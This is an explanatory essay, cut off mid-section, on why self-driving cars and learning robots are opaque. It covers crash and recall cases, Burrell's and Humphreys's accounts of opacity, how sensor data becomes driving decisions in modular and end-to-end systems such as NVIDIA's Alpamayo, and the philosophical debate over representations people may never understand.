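# The Opacity of Self-Driving Cars and Robots That Learn Their Own Representations of the World

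## What does it mean to call a robot or self-driving car opaque?

In a self-driving car, software does part or all of the driving. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings many times a second, and the software uses the measurements to steer, accelerate and brake. Engineers first tried to write the rules for this by hand, but driving produces too many situations for that to work. They turned instead to neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on large collections of examples. Many robot builders have done the same. Such a system is opaque to a person who cannot know or follow how it works. The term "opaque" covers several problems that need different solutions.

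In March 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its driving software because its cars sometimes braked too hard. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes one such situation, in which the car brakes harder than it needs to when its light has just turned green and a cyclist is in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an investigation in May 2024, after unexpected braking led to two rear-end collisions that injured motorcyclists.

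Who could say why such a car braked? A passenger feels the jolt, perhaps sees the cyclist, and guesses. An engineer at the company can open the car's logs and replay the drive. The manufacturer can also compare many such events and look for what they share, which is presumably how Zoox came to name the cyclist and the green light. A court has whatever the parties put in front of it. Even the manufacturer's answer is fairly thin, since it gives the circumstances in which the software overreacts and leaves out how the software gets from those circumstances to the brakes. The regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), has a title that names only the effect. (ADS stands for automated driving system.)

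### What happens inside a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear step, commonly one that replaces any negative sum with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

Here is an invented network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers: *x*, how near an object is on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y*, how fast the object is moving towards the car's lane in metres per second. Two neurons in the middle compute

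*a* = max(0, 1.5*x* + 0.5*y* − 1)

*b* = max(0, −*x* + 2*y* − 1)

and the output is

braking = 0.6*a* + 0.3*b*

For a cyclist at *x* = 0.8 moving at *y* = 1, the middle values are *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.2, and the braking is 0.48. If the cyclist stands still, *a* falls to 0.2 and the braking drops to 0.12, because the sum for *b* is negative and is set to zero. Without this nonlinear step, the two layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and adding more layers would gain nothing.

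The pair (0.7, 0.2) is the network's internal representation of the moving cyclist, meaning the list of numbers that encodes the network's input at that stage. The 0.7 combines nearness and sideways speed in a proportion that has no name. The inputs in this toy example at least have names, but a network in a car may start from the brightness of every pixel in several camera images, and its internal representations may contain thousands of numbers.

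In a real network nobody writes the weights. They usually start out random. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one (what a good driver did, say), and works out for each weight which direction of change would shrink the error. It then moves every weight a small step that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in weight)

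The program repeats this over a very large number of examples. According to Buijsman and Durán's *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (2024), networks typically have millions of weights, and the largest have trillions. That is far too many for anyone to watch the adjustments as they happen.

This is also why no one chooses what an internal representation encodes. In the plainest form of training, the error depends only on the final output, so any intermediate values that produce the right output will do. Even their order is arbitrary. Swapping *a* and *b* in the toy network, along with their weights, leaves its braking unchanged. Engineers choose the examples, the number of layers, the measure of error, and in some designs a stage whose outputs must carry labels such as "cyclist", but they don't choose what the unlabelled numbers stand for. A hand-written model of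 braking would have variables for distance and speed, whereas a network, as Buijsman and Durán stress, contains no explicit representation of physical quantities. It is therefore very hard to tell which patterns in the data it relies on. When the encodings match no concept that people have, the result is representational opacity.

Opacity also changes how engineers repair a system. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for the faulty line of code. Brookings' *Teaching the public about machine learning* says that correcting the learned system in a driverless car is not that simple, and that adapting such a system to driving takes extensive testing across possible situations.

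### Three sources of opacity and their remedies

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms: secrecy, lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning. She separated them because a remedy for one may not help with another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies that reasoning to AI regulation and adds other sources, such as how standards bodies translate legal norms into technical ones. Burrell's three sources explain much of the opacity of self-driving cars.

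Tesla's crash reports are an example of secrecy. In October 2025 two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, with a driver-assistance system engaged. Other vehicles struck both cars, and both drivers died. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla blacked out the crash narrative, the software version and the field for the system's approved operating area in both reports as confidential business information. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found the narrative missing from 99.9% of Tesla's driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of theirs.

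The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, which can completely change the explanation of a crash. Tesla used to redact the crash narratives of its robotaxis as well. After they became public, Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reported that a remote human operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes. In one, the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence, so studying the neural network would not have explained the crash.

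Lack of training is a different obstacle, because it remains even after a company has published everything. By early 2022 NHTSA had received 354 complaints about Teslas braking hard at highway speed for no visible reason. Drivers called it "phantom braking" and said it could happen without warning and at random. It looked random to them, but the braking may have followed quite regularly from something in the camera images. Most drivers also wouldn't know which of the car's systems had acted. Automatic emergency braking is always active, and it gives audible and visual warnings when it intervenes. The Brake Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe* reports that the complaints lacked those warnings, and that the agency used this difference to distinguish phantom braking from emergency braking. A driver who knew about the warnings could have done the same. The remedy here is teaching,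 or an expert who can explain what the car did. This can take a long time. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records that the investigation covered 695,000 cars and ran from February 2022 to June 2026.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is a mismatch between the way machine learning works, by adjusting huge numbers of quantities at once, and the scale on which people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls it "cognitive mismatch". The usual driving example is the crash that killed Joshua Brown in Florida in May 2016, when his Tesla, on Autopilot, drove into a truck crossing the highway. Tesla lent the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, an engineer to help extract the data. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes an NTSB staff member as saying that the data was enough to establish that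 the car had not detected the truck, but not why. This is ambiguous evidence for the mismatch. The investigators may have had no way to read the network, or the car may simply have recorded too little, in which case better logs would have helped.

Sources disagree about how easily each of the three kinds of opacity can be cured. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *Opacity* (2021) that experts can explain a complex program and that an order to reveal its internal workings can deal with a secret one, but that some machine-learning systems are "naturally opaque". Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) ranks secrecy as the easiest to cure, because people created it and can undo it. Where full publication would do damage, it suggests that auditors inspect the system on the public's behalf. Its only solution to the mismatch is to design systems that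 don't depend on the mechanisms that cause it. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) nearly reverses this ranking. It argues that secrecy can be hard to solve, and that solving it is sometimes not even desirable, whereas a system that generates explanations could help with both lack of training and the mismatch. Tesla's record offers some support for both views of secrecy, since the robotaxi narratives were released but the driver-assistance ones are still blacked out. Generated explanations can help only if they report what actually produced the action.

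### Opaque to whom, and when

Burrell's division concerns the causes of opacity. Most writers take their definition of it from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was thinking about computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time *t* if X does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for justifying the result.

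To call a car opaque, we therefore need to specify to whom and when. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that nobody had coned off, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox worked on the root cause from 22 June to 8 July and notified the regulator on 25 June. The braking was almost completely opaque to a firefighter at the scene, but presumably much less so to Zoox's engineers by 8 July, because they had learned more about it. Opacity can also increase, for instance when a log gets overwritten before anyone copies it.

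Under this definition, missing even one relevant element is enough to make a system opaque to someone, so most technology is opaque to most people most of the time, usually without harm. Which elements are relevant depends on the person and the purpose. In Humphreys's own example, a mathematical proof, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. Similarly, with a car, an engineer needs whatever allows a repair, and a court needs whatever bears on fault. Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, expects standards to differ in this way between companies, regulators, users and citizens, so an explanation good enough for engineers may not satisfy a sceptical campaign group.

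Humphreys also has a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to go through. If every multiplication counts as relevant, the neural networks in cars clearly are too. But knowing every multiplication might not help much. Humphreys cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, with no obvious way to find the turbulence in it. If the relevant elements are instead larger patterns, such as "dense smoke produced the same internal values as a wall", a person could in principle know them, provided someone can find them. Much of the research on reading these networks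 is done in the hope that the relevant elements are such patterns and that people can find them.

Philosophers disagree about how far opacity depends on human limits. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts in Humphreys's tradition attribute opacity to some shortcoming in the observer, and argues that certain cases, particularly in simulation and machine learning, have a different source. If so, training more experts will not reduce the opacity in those cases. Digressions & Impressions' *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats only Burrell's third source, the mismatch, as a version of Humphreys's idea. That seems too narrow for Humphreys's basic definition, which also covers a claimant given a blacked-out crash report, but it fits his stronger notion better.

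### Four things "why did it do that?" can mean

Suppose a car brakes beside a cyclist and someone asks why. They may want to know what the car detected. If the design includes a stage that outputs labelled objects, and the car stored those outputs, the log can show that it detected a cyclist on the right, and how many metres ahead.

Detecting the cyclist doesn't mean the car braked because of the cyclist. It might have braked because of a shadow further on. Finding out what made it brake takes an experiment. Researchers remove the cyclist from the recording, leave everything else unchanged, and run the software again to see whether it still brakes. This can establish a cause without anyone looking inside the network.

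A further question is how the network computed the brake command. An answer would trace the route from pixels through internal representations to that command. It would be the most useful answer for predicting what the car will do in an untested scene, but it is also where the mismatch that Burrell described causes the most trouble. In Brown's case, the NTSB answered only the question about detection.

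Or the person may be asking who is answerable. Analyzing the network can't settle that alone, because it depends on who had which duty. The usual starting point is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels. At levels 0 to 2, a human driver does at least part of the driving and supervises any automation. At levels 3 to 5, the system does all of the driving while engaged. Level 3 requires a person ready to take over on request, level 4 does not, and level 5 also has no built-in limits of place or weather.

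Tesla's driver-assistance features are level 2, so the driver is supposed to supervise software that is opaque to them. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) argues that people cannot adequately monitor a system they do not understand. The Zoox recall concerned an "automated driving system", a term the standard reserves for levels 3 to 5, where nobody on board has to supervise the system while it is engaged. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it falls outside the levels, and a car with no driving automation may still brake for a cyclist by itself.

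SAE International states that these roles are technical, not legal, and more than one party can be blamed for a crash. After Brown's death, two agencies assigned blame without needing to know why the software had missed the truck. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver for being across the road. NHTSA then concluded that Brown was also at fault, since he would have seen the truck had he been looking.

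## How do sensor signals become a driving decision?

Driving software turns measurements of light and radio waves into a trajectory, the sequence of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Conventional control code then converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The part that people struggle to interpret lies between the sensors and the trajectory, and its size depends largely on how engineers have divided up the work.

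### From light and radio waves to numbers

A camera's lens focuses light onto a chip covered with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. Filters over the cells separate red, green and blue. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a reference page on the chipmaker's driving models, the cars behind its public dataset carry seven cameras that record 1080p video at 30 frames a second. That comes to 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 colours × 30 frames × 7 cameras, or about 1.3 billion numbers a second. These numbers measure only light, and a toy car close by can fill the same pixels as a real car far away, so the software has to infer distance from the rest of the picture.

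Lidar measures distance directly, by firing a short laser pulse and timing the echo. The light travels out and back, so

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from an object 30 metres away (300,000,000 × 0.0000002 ÷ 2). The scanner repeats this measurement in many directions to build a cloud of points. Each point has a position and an echo strength, but does not show whether it belongs to a cyclist or a hedge.

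Radar does something similar with radio waves, and it also measures speed. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency:

frequency shift = 2 × closing speed × radar frequency ÷ speed of light

For a 77 GHz radar and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the Doppler shift is 2 × 10 × 77,000,000,000 ÷ 300,000,000, or about 5.1 kHz. The radar measures this shift by mixing the echo with the outgoing signal. Radar works well in fog and darkness but locates objects less precisely than lidar. It also picks up bridges and road signs, so some driver-assistance systems discard much of the data from stationary objects before identifying what any of them are.

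### The modular pipeline

The older way to build a driving system is as a modular pipeline, in which separate programs pass each other named quantities such as an object's type, position and speed. The stages are usually detection, tracking, prediction and planning. If someone is pushing a loaded bicycle across the road ahead, the system detects them, tracks their movement, predicts their path and plans the car's response.

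The detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label from a fixed list and a confidence score. It drops boxes whose score falls below a threshold and merges boxes that overlap heavily. Say the threshold is 0.5, and the detector scores a person 0.45 as a pedestrian and 0.40 as a cyclist. In a design that tests each label separately, neither label passes, even though the two scores together are quite strong evidence that somebody is there. Lowering the threshold would catch this person, but it would also make the car brake for more plastic bags. A mattress on the road may not fit any label on the list.

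The tracker links boxes from one frame to the next and estimates each object's speed. It may wait for several detections before treating an object as real, to avoid reacting to brief false detections. At ten frames a second, waiting for three more frames takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres. The tracker may also merge two people walking close together into one track. Some trackers discard an object's history when its label changes, as the one in an Uber test car did before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

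The predictor predicts a few likely futures for each tracked object and usually leaves out the improbable ones. Finally, the planner compares possible trajectories, adding up penalties for risk of collision, broken traffic rules and discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest total. In a strict pipeline the planner has no access to the images, so if the detector dropped the person with the bicycle, the planner can't recover them.

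These losses can be dangerous, but they are fairly easy to find afterwards. If the car kept its logs, an engineer can see that the box scored 0.45, below the threshold of 0.5. Engineers can also test each stage alone, for instance by giving the planner an invented list of objects and checking that it brakes. The pipeline is still partly opaque, because the detector is usually a neural network whose internal numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. But those numbers stay within stages whose inputs and outputs people can read.

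### From one steering number to end-to-end driving

An end-to-end model removes most of those boundaries. Engineers train it as a whole to turn sensor data into movement, with few or no named quantities in between. A small neural network called ALVINN steered a car on public roads this way in 1989. Around 2004, a US defence research project named DAVE drove a radio-controlled car through a junk-filled alley, though in complex surroundings it crashed about every 20 metres.

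Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, tried again at NVIDIA with far more data and computing power. Their network, which had about 250,000 weights, took the picture from one front camera and output a single number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn in metres. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres is 0.02, and straight ahead is 0. The team trained the network to match human drivers' steering, using examples from about 72 hours of driving. Good drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained too few examples of how to recover. The team therefore added shifted and rotated views of the road, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

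Bojarski and colleagues trained their network without labelling the edges of the road, yet the output of its first two layers clearly showed the outline of an unpaved road. A picture of a forest produced mostly noise. The team intended the last three layers to act as a steering controller, but notes that end-to-end training allows no clear boundary between the parts that extract features and the parts that steer. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a look back at the project, reports that the team did not know at the start whether the approach could scale to production or outperform traditional ones.

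Ten years later, companies differ mainly in how many named quantities they keep. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes EMMA, a research model from the robotaxi operator Waymo that takes in camera images, a command such as "turn left" and the car's past motion, and outputs future waypoints. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* compares this kind of design to the way Tesla and the British company Wayve describe their own systems. It's hard to tell from outside how many named quantities Tesla keeps. Its documentation, as ByteByteGo summarises it, also describes networks for each camera that sort the image into categories.

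Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the model in the company's cars. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, handles scenes that need more interpretation. The fast component outputs labelled objects and embeddings, which are lists of unnamed numbers that later stages use. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a decoder then producing driving actions and predictions about other road users. Because the decoder receives both labelled objects and embeddings, a log of the labelled objects covers only part of its input.

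NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz run an end-to-end model and a classical system in parallel, according to NVIDIA staff on a test ride in a Mercedes CLA in March 2026 (Response.jp, *自動運転AI「Alpamayo」を体験、考えて走るAIの実力…GTC 2026*, 2026). Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes the classical one as a safety system.

### One planner in numbers

Companies publish few details of the networks in their cars, so the computation is easier to follow in a research model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner that uses one front camera, and they kept it simple so that they could study how it works internally.

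| Stage | Numbers | Can a person read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 512 × 512 pixels | 786,432 | Yes, as a picture |
| Past motion and route | 99 | Yes |
| Image tokens, 1,024 × 384 | 393,216 | No |
| Query | 384 | No |
| Controls for 50 trajectories of 20 steps | 2,000 | Yes, as acceleration and turning rate |
| Scores | 50 | Yes, as predicted distances in metres |

The image first goes through a vision network that other researchers had already trained. The network divides the image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches and produces a "token" of 384 numbers for each of the 1,024 patches. Unlike a pixel's red value, which stands for an amount of red light, the individual numbers in a token have no agreed meaning. Each number also reflects other parts of the image, because the network mixes information between patches.

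Separately, the planner takes in the car's position, velocity and acceleration, each in two directions, at 16 moments over the past four seconds, for a total of 96 numbers. Three more numbers encode whether the route goes left, right or straight on. A layer of weights turns these 99 numbers into a list of 384, called the query, which the planner uses to extract the information relevant to planning from the image.

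The network gathers this information in four rounds, using a method called attention. In each round, it compares the query with all 1,024 tokens and gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It then adds a weighted average of information from the tokens to the query. If the tokens covering a red traffic light together get a weight of 0.6, the light will dominate that average. The network calculates these weighted averages eight times in parallel, with different weights. After the fourth round, the query is still only 384 numbers long, and everything the camera contributes to the trajectory has to pass through it. That makes the query a convenient place to look for features, and Gagvani and colleagues looked for them there.

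Named quantities return at the next step. From the final query, the network computes 50 candidate plans, each with an acceleration and a turning rate for 20 steps of a quarter of a second. Ordinary equations of motion, which engineers wrote by hand, turn these into positions:

distance covered in a step = speed × 0.25

new speed = speed + acceleration × 0.25

Anyone can check the braking calculation. A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared covers 2.5 metres in the first quarter-second step and 2.25 metres in the second. It stops after ten steps, having covered 13.75 metres.

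A further network then gives each candidate a score and the planner picks the lowest. The score is a prediction of the average displacement between the candidate and the path that the human driver took:

average displacement = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₂₀) ÷ 20

Here *d*₁ is the distance in metres between the two paths at the first step, *d*₂ at the second, and so on. During training, the software can calculate these distances exactly because the recording shows where the driver went. On a new scene, the network has to estimate them.

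The score estimates how closely a candidate path resembles a human driver's, and no part of it represents the risk of a collision. If the planner scores braking at 0.9 and swerving at 1.3, an engineer can tell which one the network rated as more human-like, but not what in the picture made the difference. The scorer also makes mistakes. When Gagvani and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates by their true distance from the human path, the planner's pick came 16.7th on average. It was still only 1.40 metres from the human path on average over five seconds, slightly closer than the picks of three comparable planners, which averaged between 1.48 and 1.50 metres. These tests used recordings, and the planner never controlled a car.

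### A model that writes a reason first

This planner turns its query directly into trajectories, while other designs add a step in between that people can read. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs movements. In it, a vision-language model writes a short statement of reasoning, and a separate, smaller network called the action expert generates the trajectory.

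The images again become tokens. A 448-by-280-pixel image yields 160 tokens, so four frames from each of four cameras would yield 2,560. The vision-language model processes these along with the car's recent motion and writes its reasoning one word or word fragment at a time. It might write "slow down because a cyclist is moving into the lane". To produce training examples, annotators identified the likely causes of a driver's action from the two seconds before it. They matched the action to a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and wrote a sentence linking the causes to the decision. Other AI models produced most of the examples in much the same way.

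While the vision-language model processes its input, it stores intermediate numbers for every token, whether the token came from an image, the motion record or the sentence. The action expert reads all of these numbers. Information about the cyclist can therefore reach the trajectory through the sentence or directly from the image tokens, so only an experiment can show whether the sentence affects the trajectory.

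The action expert generates the trajectory through a method called flow matching. It begins with random numbers, two for each of 64 future moments, and moves them in ten small steps towards a plausible set of accelerations and curvatures:

new value = old value + 0.1 × predicted direction

Suppose one acceleration starts at a random value of 0.8 and the right value is −2.0, which is moderate braking. A perfect network would predict a direction of −2.8 each time, and ten steps of −0.28 would bring the value to −2.0. Equations of motion then convert the 64 pairs into a path covering 6.4 seconds. In a test car, the whole process took 99 milliseconds. Because the process starts from random numbers, the same scene can produce a different trajectory each time it runs, so replaying a decision exactly would also require a record of those numbers.

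The current version, Alpamayo 2 Super, keeps this division. It has 34 billion weights, which NVIDIA released in August 2026. On 1 December NVIDIA announced a related model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, for industrial vehicles, humanoids and other mobile robots. The published driving models are too large for a production car, so engineers use them as "teachers" and transfer their behaviour to smaller networks. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with such networks around late 2026 or early 2027. If engineers transfer the driving but not the written reasoning, the network in the car could be harder to interpret than the published one.

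### What end-to-end training gains and loses

The main argument for end-to-end training is that each part of the network adjusts to whatever improves the final result. In a modular pipeline, a lane detector learns to mark painted lines accurately, including lines that do not affect where the car should go. Bojarski and colleagues argued that engineers choose such intermediate goals because people can interpret them, which does not guarantee the best driving. End-to-end training can also avoid some of the losses described earlier, because a faint sign of a person that would fail a detector's threshold can still shift the car's trajectory a little.

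End-to-end models also lose information, because they have to compress camera data to run fast enough. One option in *Alpamayo-R1* reduces the views from seven cameras to 288 tokens. The network learns what to leave out, so there is no threshold in a file that an engineer can look up.

The published figures don't show whether end-to-end models drive better than a well-built modular pipeline, because they compare end-to-end models with each other. Compared with an end-to-end model that produced only trajectories, adding written reasoning in *Alpamayo-R1* improved planning accuracy by up to 12% on difficult cases, and in simulation it cut the rate of leaving the road by 35% and the rate of close encounters by 25%. Gagvani and colleagues also compared their planner with other end-to-end planners. The industry's shift towards end-to-end training is some evidence that it works better, since companies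 can run private comparisons, but *Alpamayo-R1* describes current end-to-end models as fragile in rare and dangerous situations.

The choice of test also matters. An open-loop test compares the model's trajectory with a recording, so nothing reacts to the model. If the model changes lanes, the car alongside still moves as it did in the recording. A closed-loop test carries out each action in a simulator, and the scene changes in response. NVIDIA reports both for Alpamayo 2 Super. In the open-loop test, the best of six sampled trajectories was on average 0.911 metres from the human path, compared with 0.916 metres for a predecessor less than a third of its size. In the closed-loop test, the larger model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and the predecessor scored 1.37 ± 0.10. Those ranges overlap, so these results don't establish that the larger model drives better.

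Motzkus and Bernhard point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) that end-to-end training removes the interfaces that let engineers test a system module by module. Engineers then fix errors by changing the training data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that rivals' reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. Waymo has a commercial reason to argue this, since its competitors hope to do without a system as elaborate as Waymo's.

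### How much auxiliary outputs restore

Engineers try to recover some of the lost visibility by having the network produce extra outputs that people can read. A common one is an occupancy map, an overhead grid of the scene in which each cell holds the probability that something is there. Others include depth maps, boxes around objects and short labels for the intended manoeuvre, such as "yield". If the car fails to slow for a cyclist and the occupancy map shows an empty road, an engineer has good reason to suspect a perception error.

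What such a map reveals about the decision depends on whether the planner uses it. In some designs, such as modular pipelines, the planner works from the map, so an error in the map can directly cause an error in the path. Often, however, the map comes from a side branch. The planner of Gagvani and colleagues has a side branch that estimates the distance to each part of the scene, in order to make the image tokens retain geometric information during training. The trajectories come from the tokens through the query, never from the depth map. The depth map could therefore place a cyclist at exactly the right distance even if the query picked up nothing about the cyclist, and the planner could also produce a sound trajectory when the depth map is poor.

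Gagvani and colleagues say that occupancy maps and similar outputs give clues about how a model understands the scene but reveal little about its inner workings. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a realistic prediction of future images or occupancy may still lack the geometry or uncertainty that safe control needs, so the important test is whether it improves the driving decision. They also warn that written reasoning may be a rationalisation of an action that a separate planner has already produced.

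Auxiliary outputs are also predictions and can be wrong. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 2 Super's manoeuvre labels on 94,000 clips. The overlap between predicted and correct labels, as a share of everything that either one covered, was about 75% for sideways movement and 62% for speed. So a mismatch between the label and the trajectory is a reason to look more closely, but the error may be in the label.

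Waymo's explicit lists of objects and lanes are perhaps more useful for catching bad decisions than for explaining them. According to ByteByteGo, the lists allow software to run safety checks while the car is moving. Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that monitors every trajectory its driving model proposes. Such a layer could reject a path that runs through a cyclist even if engineers could not explain why the model proposed it, and the log would at least record the rejection. Waymo says this layer is also based on AI, so engineers may have to explain its decisions too.

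## Must people understand representations that a machine built for itself?

People may not need to know what the numbers inside the driving network mean if a safety layer can reject a dangerous path. Some philosophers doubt that people could always find out. Others think people can manage without knowing, either because they control the rest of the system or because a good enough driving record makes an explanation unnecessary.

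### The case that some representations are beyond us

The term "representational opacity" comes from Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*. (This is Rafael Alvarado, not the Ramón Alvarado who wrote *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*.) They noticed that a machine's representations can have features that match no familiar concept, and asked whether some of them are "permanently unknowable". Humphreys returned to the idea in later papers, which Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, reconstructs in order to dispute it. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

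1. People design a network's architecture, but the computer constructs the details of its internal representations during training.
2. These representations are implicit. To find out what one refers to, a person has to transform it or draw inferences from it, and often nobody knows how.
3. They are also distributed. Many neurons share in encoding one feature, and each neuron helps to encode many features.
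4. Nothing in training forces the encoded features to match human concepts.
5. People understand a representation only by translating it into concepts that they have or could acquire.

Therefore, some of a network's representations may be ones that people can never understand.

A tiny example shows what "implicit" and "distributed" mean. Let *c* be 1 if there is a cyclist ahead and 0 if not, and let *w* be 1 if the road is wet and 0 if it is dry. Training might settle on two internal values:

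*p* = *c* + *w*

*q* = *c* − *w*

A cyclist on a dry road gives (*p*, *q*) = (1, 1), and an empty wet road gives (1, −1). *p* is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a cyclist is present. Neither does *q*, which is 0 both for a cyclist on a wet road and for an empty dry one. Anyone who knows the scheme can work out whether a cyclist is present by calculating *c* = (*p* + *q*) ÷ 2, which is 1 if there is a cyclist and 0 if there isn't. In a real network nobody supplies that formula, and a researcher may not know to look for cyclists and wetness.

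A representation can be implicit and distributed and still be knowable. The pessimistic conclusion depends much more on the claim that training can produce features for which people have no concept. Some evidence supports this claim. Stickers on a road sign can make a network misread the sign while people still read it easily, so the network must be responding to something that people ignore. But people may still be able to learn to describe what the network responds to.

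On one view in the philosophy of science, a network's intermediate numbers are just adjustable quantities that represent nothing until a person interprets them, so there is no hidden content for people to miss. The problem seems to remain, though, because researchers would still have to construct an interpretation good enough to predict what the car will do.

### Is the obstacle strangeness or size?

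One way to test the argument is to ask which property of neural networks makes them opaque. Take a model that people find easy to follow, such as a short flowchart of if-then rules, add one property of neural networks, and see whether people can still follow it. The answer depends on what they want to know. They may want to know why the model gives a certain output for a certain input, or how training produced its weights. Philosophers who apply this test get the following results:

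| Property added | Hides why an input leads to an output? | Hides how training produced the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinear steps | No | No |
| Intermediate quantities with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Learning from small batches in random order | No | Yes, unless the order can't affect the result |

Only the fourth row bears on Humphreys. The toy braking network's mix of nearness and sideways speed has no name, but anyone can read its formula and see what raises its value. Physicists do something similar when they multiply mass by velocity and call the product momentum. On this account, a nameless quantity becomes incomprehensible only when it combines too many other quantities.

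If size is the main obstacle, a smaller model that imitates the large one should help, but it has to leave things out, and the smaller it is, the less faithful it tends to be. Researchers have removed 95% of the weights from some networks with little loss of performance. The same cut would still leave Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA's driving model, with 1.7 billion weights. So even if this reply is right that the features are not alien, it gives little reason to expect that anyone will read a whole driving network.

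People can know how a network learns without knowing what it has learned. In particle physics, researchers found out what a network relied on without studying its weights or its training. They trained it to pick out simulated traces of a hypothetical particle, then removed information about the particle's mass from the data. For one version of the particle, the network could no longer pick out the traces at all. For another, it kept some of its ability until the researchers also removed information about the directions in which the decay products flew.

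Removing a cyclist from a recorded drive works the same way. But the physicists knew which quantities to remove because they understood the simulation that produced the data. The pessimistic argument is strongest when a network relies on a pattern that nobody has a concept for, because nobody will think of removing it. Roads are probably an easier case than particle physics, because people designed lanes, signs and signals to be recognisable, and most of what a good driver attends to has a name.

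### Control through the parts that people can read

Ratti accepts that networks are opaque in this way but denies that people lose control as a result. Ratti's account of control has two conditions, adapted from a debate about responsibility for autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires that a scientific tool respond to standards the relevant experts accept, and that someone can establish this. *Tracing* requires that at least one expert can follow, in the terms of their own field, how the tool reaches its result. The more fully a tool meets both conditions, the more control people have.

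A network that labels a scan as cancerous because of some non-medical mark in the image fails the tracking condition. A driving network that brakes for a kind of shadow often seen with cyclists would fail it too, even if it usually braked at the right time.

Ratti first replies to Humphreys that opacity matters for some goals and not others. In cancer research, biologists can't interpret a large network, so they can't use it to explain how a tumour develops. But they can still use it to sort tumours into types and check those types against clinical and laboratory measurements.

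Ratti also points out that internal representations are only one part of a machine-learning system. People define the problem, collect the data and decide what counts as good performance. These decisions can matter a great deal. Suppose engineers test two opaque hazard detectors on scenes that contain 100 real hazards. Detector A raises 120 alarms, of which 90 are correct. Detector B raises 80, of which 76 are correct. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of hazards that the detector catches. A common score combines them:

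F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The engineers choose β, which sets how much recall matters compared with precision.

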